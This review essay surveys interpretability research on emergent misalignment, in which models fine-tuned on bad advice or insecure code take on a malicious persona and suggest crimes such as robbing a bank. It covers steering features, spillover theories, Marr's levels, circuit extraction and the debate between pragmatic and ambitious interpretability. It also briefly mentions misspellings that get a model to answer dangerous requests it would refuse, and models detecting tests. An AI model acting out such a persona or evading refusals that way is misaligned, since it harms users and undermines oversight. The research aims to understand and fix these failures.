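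OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activity had fallen after training on bad advice. The one that fell most seems to represent the model's usual manner as a helpful assistant. Raising it again brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. For many of these features, lowering their activity in the original model had little effect. Losing the assistant's character is therefore a different change from taking on a villain's, and the explanation that the model "adopted a bad persona" doesn't distinguish between them.

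However, the feature explanation depends heavily on the persona explanation. The researchers named the toxic persona feature by reading the texts that activate it and recognizing a type of character. Without that name, the feature is one of 2.1 million directions in activation space, and nobody would expect it to affect advice about money without testing it.

Which explanation has priority again depends on the question. The persona mostly explains why the model suggested robbing a bank rather than freelancing, and the feature mainly provides evidence that the persona explanation is true. But the persona can't explain why lowering one feature fixed the insecure-code model and not the legal one, since both models supposedly adopted a bad persona.

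Neither explains why training on bad car advice changes the model's character and not just its advice about cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original training had already taught the model many characters, and that strengthening a bad one is an easy way to make the wrong answers more likely. The experiment with o3-mini supports this, because a reward is a single number for each answer, which seems far too little information to create a bad character from scratch. The change is also easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model back to roughly 0% misalignment.

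### Is there really a persona?

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes steering experiments similar to those on GPT-4o, using smaller, open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers strengthen candidate features in normal models to see whether misalignment appears, and weaken them in misaligned models to see whether it fades.

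*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model's activations contain a direction that predicts a behaviour and can be used to change it. The second is that the model has a disposition, which it carries into situations it was never trained on. Steering is good evidence for the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because steering can make a model act like a villain whether or not it has a villain's disposition.

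The same paper describes two rival explanations that involve no persona. Minegishi and colleagues propose that training that changes one feature also changes others close to it in activation space. Features are close together if they often occurred together in the original training text. Wyse and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model follows instructions more readily and perceives hostile intent.

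The spillover theory is hard to distinguish from the persona theory, because the things a villain says and does tend to occur together in text. One test would be to find two bad behaviours whose features are close together but which don't suit the same character. If training a model on one produced the other, spillover would be the better explanation. The persona would then be a convenient summary of which features are close together, and the features would have priority in explaining why the behaviour spread.

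*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still became malicious, its change in character wouldn't depend on a general collapse of that ability. The experiment requires both levels of description, because researchers would have to compare the characters' answers and measure how the model represents the characters.

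### Up from the parts or down from the task?

Researchers disagree about which level to start from. Most work in mechanistic interpretability starts with components and builds up. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), this work assumes that features are the basic units, that weights connect them into circuits, and that the same features and circuits appear in different models.

One can also start with the task and work down, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) do in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They took this as evidence that the mind applies rules to symbols, and argued that neural networks couldn't be good models of it. Neural networks now have much of this ability, so Griffiths and colleagues conclude that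 it is no longer good evidence that the mind applies rules to symbols.

They still think symbolic systems such as grammar and logic have explanatory value. In Marr's terms, these systems belong to the computational level because they describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve. The network's own processes, which only approximate the ideal solution, belong to the algorithmic level. Language models learn from text and code that symbolic systems helped to generate, which helps explain why their output follows the rules of grammar so closely.

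For example, we can tell from Claude's correct sums that it is adding, but not how it adds. Starting from the task also does little to explain a model's lapses. Griffiths and colleagues mention that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, and no rule of grammar explains that.

Starting with the parts can produce explanations that are too narrow. Griffiths and colleagues note that researchers found a language model circuit that identifies who received something in sentences like "John gave a drink to Mary". The circuit stops working when the sentence structure changes slightly. If the model can still identify the recipient, the circuit explains only the model's success with one type of sentence, not its general ability.

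He, Achterberg and colleagues recommend using several levels together, as Vilas and colleagues did in a separate paper the same year, mainly because each level limits what can be true at the others. Knowing the task narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the components rules out algorithms those components couldn't run. To study deception, they would first ask what counts as lying for an AI system, then how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and finally which layers and attention heads carry out these computations. They think researchers have neglected the first question.

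Some of their arguments are weaker than this one. They say that lower-level descriptions reveal little about behaviour because behaviour emerges from the organization of many neurons, just as studying one bird won't reveal the rules of flocking. The comparison shows that describing one bird isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a description of all the birds would leave anything out. They also say that understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three of Marr's levels, although Marr thought that some facts need only one or two.

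The two cases from 2025 support their main recommendation. To study addition, Lindsey and colleagues plotted when each feature was active for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, a plot that made sense only because they knew the task. The features then showed that the model did not use the obvious algorithm. Emergent misalignment was first noticed as strange behaviour, and the features then suggested explanations that the researchers could test.

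### How much can researchers recover in 2026?

Grouping features by hand is slow, and several research teams have tried to automate it. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces the important neurons, sorts them into groups and writes a description of each group. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them.

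Patel and colleagues tested their automated method on questions with a hidden middle step. An example from Lindsey and colleagues is the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the middle step is Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Patel and colleagues' method found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 such questions, but the researchers knew in advance what that step should be. They also ran the method on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, where they had no known middle step to check against, and used it there only to flag interesting cases for people to examine.

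*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for modular addition and similar arithmetic in models of several sizes. These circuits contain waves like those in Nanda and colleagues' small addition network. Their "behavioural preservation", a measure of how well they reproduce what the full model does, falls as the models grow.

| Model | Parts in the circuit | Connections | Behaviour preserved |
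|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 341 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 1,847 | 0.91 |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 3,412 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | 347 | 8,923 | 0.82 |

If these figures are correct, the algorithm that explains a toy network also explains part of what a much larger one does on the same task. But modular arithmetic is about the easiest case, because researchers already know what to look for. A circuit with 8,923 connections is also much harder to understand than the four steps that describe the small network, and it still doesn't account for all of the behaviour.

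None of this work gives a complete algorithm for a deployed model. Today's methods recover single steps, such as Texas or "ends in 5", much more reliably than whole procedures. Most of the models studied are also small or old by the standards of 2026, so it's uncertain how well the results apply to the most capable ones.

### Is a complete explanation possible?

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the small addition network and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the hope of fully understanding a model hadn't worked out. He said models had proved too complicated and messy for researchers to offer the strong safety guarantees that some people want. He has become enthusiastic about probes, which are simple tests for whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information.

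His team has changed its work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its statement of the new approach, recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and trying complicated ones only if these fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that someone is testing it, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

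*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that the older programme is still viable. It points to circuits that are becoming simpler while still matching what the network does, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so asking for practical results too early might prevent the most important discoveries. That's a fair point about how to fund research, but it gives no reason to think that a simple enough explanation of a large language model exists.

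The two sides have partly different goals. According to a summary of the interview by its host, Rob Wiblin, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful for safety if other techniques filled the gaps. This seems reasonable for a monitor that looks for signs of trouble. An explanation requires more complete detection, because missing one step can make it wrong. If an answer depended on five concepts and researchers had an independent 90% chance of detecting each, they would find all five only 59% of the time.

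An incomplete description of a model can still have explanatory priority if there is evidence that the omitted details make no difference to the fact being explained. Nanda and colleagues' ablations provided such evidence for the small addition network. Lindsey and colleagues showed that certain features matter to Claude's arithmetic. This is a weaker result because it leaves open how much the rest of the model matters.
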